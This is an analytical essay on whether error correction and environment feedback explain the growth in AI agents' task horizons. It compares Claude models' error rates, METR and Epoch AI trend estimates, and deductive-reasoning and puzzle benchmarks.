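On one set of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left a third as many uncorrected. If uncorrected errors limit the length of task an agent can finish, task length grew faster than the fall in errors alone would predict. But this evidence covers only two models, and wider comparisons don't consistently show faster growth on tasks with feedback. In METR's 2025 estimates, time horizons on contest mathematics, where a model gets no feedback, doubled about as fast as those on software.

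### Fewer errors and better recovery on desktop tasks

The desktop figures come from the runs that Duan and colleagues annotated.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 304 | 339 | |
| Errors | 588 | 343 | |
| Errors corrected | 268 | 226 | |
| Errors per run | 1.93 | 1.01 | 1.91 |
| Share of errors left uncorrected | 54.4% | 34.1% | 1.60 |
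| Uncorrected errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 | 3.05 |

Uncorrected errors per run are the product of the two rows above them, so the improvements multiply too:

1.91 × 1.60 ≈ 3.05

On a logarithmic scale, about 58% of the improvement came from making fewer errors and 42% from correcting a larger share of them. If the share corrected had not grown, Sonnet 4.5 would have left 0.55 uncorrected errors per run instead of 0.35.

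Under the recovery formula, task length is inversely proportional to the rate of uncorrected errors, so task length would have tripled. Fewer errors alone would have slightly less than doubled it. The two models came out about seven months apart in 2025, so tripling would mean a doubling every 4.4 months, compared with every 7.5 months from fewer errors alone. The 4.4-month figure is close to METR's estimate for software tasks of 131 days, or 4.3 months (95% interval 107 to 161 days).

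That match could easily be a coincidence. METR measured both Claude models directly, and their horizons on its original tasks were 56 minutes (28 to 94) and 122 minutes (59 to 252), a 2.2-fold increase. When METR reran the same tasks with different evaluation software, the increase was 2.8-fold. Both results lie between the 1.9-fold increase predicted from fewer errors and the 3.05-fold figure that includes recovery, but the intervals are too wide to show which is closer. METR's tasks are also mostly programming rather than desktop work.

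Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left 0.31 errors per run uncorrected, slightly fewer than Sonnet 4.5. It corrected a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it made only 0.79 errors per run. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it made 2.4 times fewer errors, while the share it left uncorrected was only 1.4 times smaller. How much recovery contributes therefore depends on which models are compared.

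The split is illustrative and does not measure growth in horizons. It is based on errors per run, not per step. If Sonnet 4.5 finished the same tasks in half as many steps, its error rate per step would be about the same as the older model's, and the drop in errors per run would come from shorter runs. The annotators also counted repeated failed attempts at the same problem as one error, so an agent that got stuck early had little chance to make more errors.

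The annotators' checks left 304 of the older model's 360 runs, compared with 339 of 360 for Sonnet 4.5. If the removed runs had unusually many errors, the older model's error count is too low. Even if every error were independent, the sample would only narrow the recovery factor to between about 1.35 and 1.9.

### Growth in horizons across domains

If feedback speeds up growth, horizons should grow faster on tasks that provide feedback. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons from public scores on nine benchmarks. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

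| Work | Feedback during the task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | Error messages and test results | About 4 months |
| Practice papers for AIME, a school mathematics contest | None | About 3 months |
| Using websites and desktop applications | The changed page or screen | Similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Continuous view of the road | About 20 months |

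These rates don't rise with the amount of feedback. Horizons grew at least as fast in contest mathematics as in software, and most slowly in driving, where the system sees the result of every turn almost at once. Many driving mistakes can't be undone, so the slow growth there is consistent with the recovery model. But it counts against the idea that quick feedback is enough by itself for fast growth.

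The mathematics figure is rough. METR had no timed human attempts at the contest questions, so it estimated how a contestant should divide three hours among 15 of them, then adjusted for how rarely a good contestant solves the harder ones. For another mathematics benchmark, one of METR's researchers timed himself. Many of the horizons are also longer or shorter than any task in their benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the strongest models did almost as well on questions that take people longer, so METR could not estimate those models' horizons reliably.

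In April 2026, Epoch AI used data since 2023 to check whether the rate of AI progress had changed. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch's general index of capabilities, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

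The exception was WeirdML, where scores rose at a steady rate. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code for machine-learning tasks, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such a restricted setting, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. So progress sped up on mathematics questions, which offer little or no feedback, but not on a programming benchmark that allows several tries.

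### How deep models can reason without feedback

Deduction benchmarks with adjustable depth don't require estimates of how long tasks take people. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave eight reasoning models facts and if-then rules and asked whether a statement followed. The depth of a problem is the longest chain of rules between the statement and the facts. Half the statements could be proved, so guessing would score 50%.

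The models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, including those around depth five, where earlier benchmarks stopped and older models had struggled. Most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12, then its accuracy fell sharply. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate to depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20. All eight models came out between February and April 2026, so the results leave out the newest models.

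Depth greatly understates the work, because each rule can have several conditions and each condition can need rules of its own. The median problem has 95 rules at depth 10 and 1,820 at depth 20. GPT-5.5 would score 67% if it solved 34% of the problems and gave the same answer to all the rest. If one mistake with any rule was enough to fail a problem, the compounding formula implies an error rate of about one in 1,700 rules.

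Going from depth 10 to depth 20 requires a model to handle 19 times as many rules. If a model family doubled the number of rules it could handle every few months, it would gain only two or three levels of depth with each doubling. On a chart, its depth would rise in a nearly straight line while its capacity for inference grew exponentially.

Some of the failures had little to do with depth. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same long list, accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. Depth-0 questions only require finding a fact in the list, and the models answered 99% of them correctly when the list was short, so finding a fact in a long list was a problem in itself. Many models also increasingly answered that a statement could not be proved, whether or not it could. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements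 but identified the missing fact for only 34 of them.

A standard Prolog interpreter, a program that applies such rules automatically, solves even the largest of these problems in about half a second. An agent that could run one would have an enormous advantage over a model answering alone. But the advantage would come from handing the deduction to another program, and the agent could gain it without ever correcting a mistake.

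*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the older model in the desktop comparison, had a per-step accuracy of 98.7% on one of three kinds of problem. At that rate, the compounding formula predicts 52% success on 50-step problems, and the model got 55% right. Its estimated per-step accuracy on the other two kinds was 92.9% and 86.3%, which implies that success would fall to 50% at about nine and five steps, compared with 53 for the first kind. The same model's horizon in steps can therefore vary tenfold, depending on what a step involves.

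Training can extend depth without giving a model any feedback during the test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used reinforcement learning to teach models artificial logic problems and recorded how much training they needed to reach 90% accuracy. Training time *T* followed a power law in proof depth *D*:

*T* ∝ *D*^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 for problems with only simple if-then rules and 2.60 for the most complex logic, which included "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Ten times as much training would therefore increase depth about ninefold on the simplest problems and 2.4-fold on the hardest. If the trend continued beyond the depths tested, exponential growth in training would produce exponential growth in depth. Training rewarded right answers, but the models got no feedback while solving the test problems.

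### Written reasoning and a puzzle checker

A reasoning model can notice and correct a mistake in its own working, so growth in task horizons without environment feedback may still involve error recovery. Models that must answer immediately have much less opportunity to correct themselves. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on logic problems up to six steps deep. On one of its two problem sets, models that answered directly did no better than chance from depth two onwards. With written reasoning, Qwen 3 got more than 90% right on both sets.

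*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found a similar divide. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning failed as soon as a problem needed more than one inference. The older DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, kept its error rate below 1%, although errors became more common with depth. Neither study tracks direct answers over several model generations, so neither gives a growth rate.

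*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on Sudoku and other logic puzzles. In one condition, a model had to give the whole solution in a single reply. In the other, it could enter moves one at a time and ask a program to check the board and report which rule it had broken and where. The puzzles are closed-form deduction problems, but the checker adds environment feedback.

| Claude model | Extended reasoning | Solved in one reply | Solved with the checker |
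|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | Off | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | Off | 0.3% | 30.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | On | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | On | 27.3% | 33.3% |

With extended reasoning off, Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 only when the models received feedback from the checker. With extended reasoning on, success rose about 4.6-fold without feedback and fivefold with it. Feedback appears to have greatly affected the improvement only when the models lacked another way to work through the puzzle.

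With reasoning off, the models attempted only 30 puzzles with the checker, so the increase from 3.3% to 30% is from one solved puzzle to nine. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on attempted a different, larger set. A model using the checker can also write between moves, which lets it do some reasoning even with reasoning off. This doesn't always help, since GPT-5.2 with reasoning off solved none of the puzzles even with the checker.

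GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gained much more from the checker than Opus 4.6 did with reasoning on. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2's score rose from 20.2% to 56.0%, while Opus's rose from 28.6% to 33.3%. But on the full set of 300 puzzles, 35% of GPT-5.2's single-reply requests failed before returning an answer, mostly after two to three hours. Some of its gain may therefore have come from splitting the work into shorter requests.

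### Why faster growth would not prove that feedback caused it

Even if horizons had grown much faster on tasks with feedback, something other than feedback could have been the cause. For example, mathematics and programming offer different amounts of feedback, but models may have improved quickly at both because developers can easily train them on both. Epoch AI points out that developers increased reinforcement learning, computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months, so a faster trend from that time can't be attributed to any one of them.

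Agents may also use more time and computation on each attempt. Runs with the puzzle checker had a median of 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221 turns and more than 14 hours. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting cost $9.74 per attempt. In the Prolog tests, most models could write no more than 64,000 tokens. The two Qwen3.5 models had a limit of about 82,000 and still often ran out before giving an answer. If budgets for agents grow each year while limits on single answers stay fixed, agents' horizons will grow faster even if their recovery rate doesn't change.

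Human minutes can't be converted into inference steps either. METR found that the length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81.7% right on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps. A horizon that doubles in minutes may therefore involve twice as many steps or almost no additional ones.

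### The missing measurement

To answer this question, researchers would need to measure the error rate *e*, the recovery rate *r* and the time horizon of several generations of models on the same set of tasks that cover a wide range of lengths. They would also need to count each agent's steps and give every model the same budget.

In a hypothetical example, an older model has a 4% error rate and corrects half its errors, while a newer one has a 2% error rate and corrects 80%.

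| | Older model | Newer model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% length predicted without recovery | 17 steps | 34 steps | Twofold |
| 50% length predicted with recovery | 34 steps | 173 steps | Fivefold |

If the measured length also grew fivefold, recovery would be a good explanation for the growth that greater accuracy can't account for. Only twofold growth would suggest that most of the extra corrections made no difference to success. If the length grew twentyfold, the newer model must have improved in some other way, such as learning to do tasks that the older one could not do at all.

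Waugh's puzzles could provide some of these data without human annotators. Each has only one solution, so a program could record every wrong entry and whether the model later removed it. The program would have to allow for entries that a model makes just to see where they lead. The puzzles are less suitable for measuring a horizon, because the number of moves explains only about 9% of the variation in how often models solve them.
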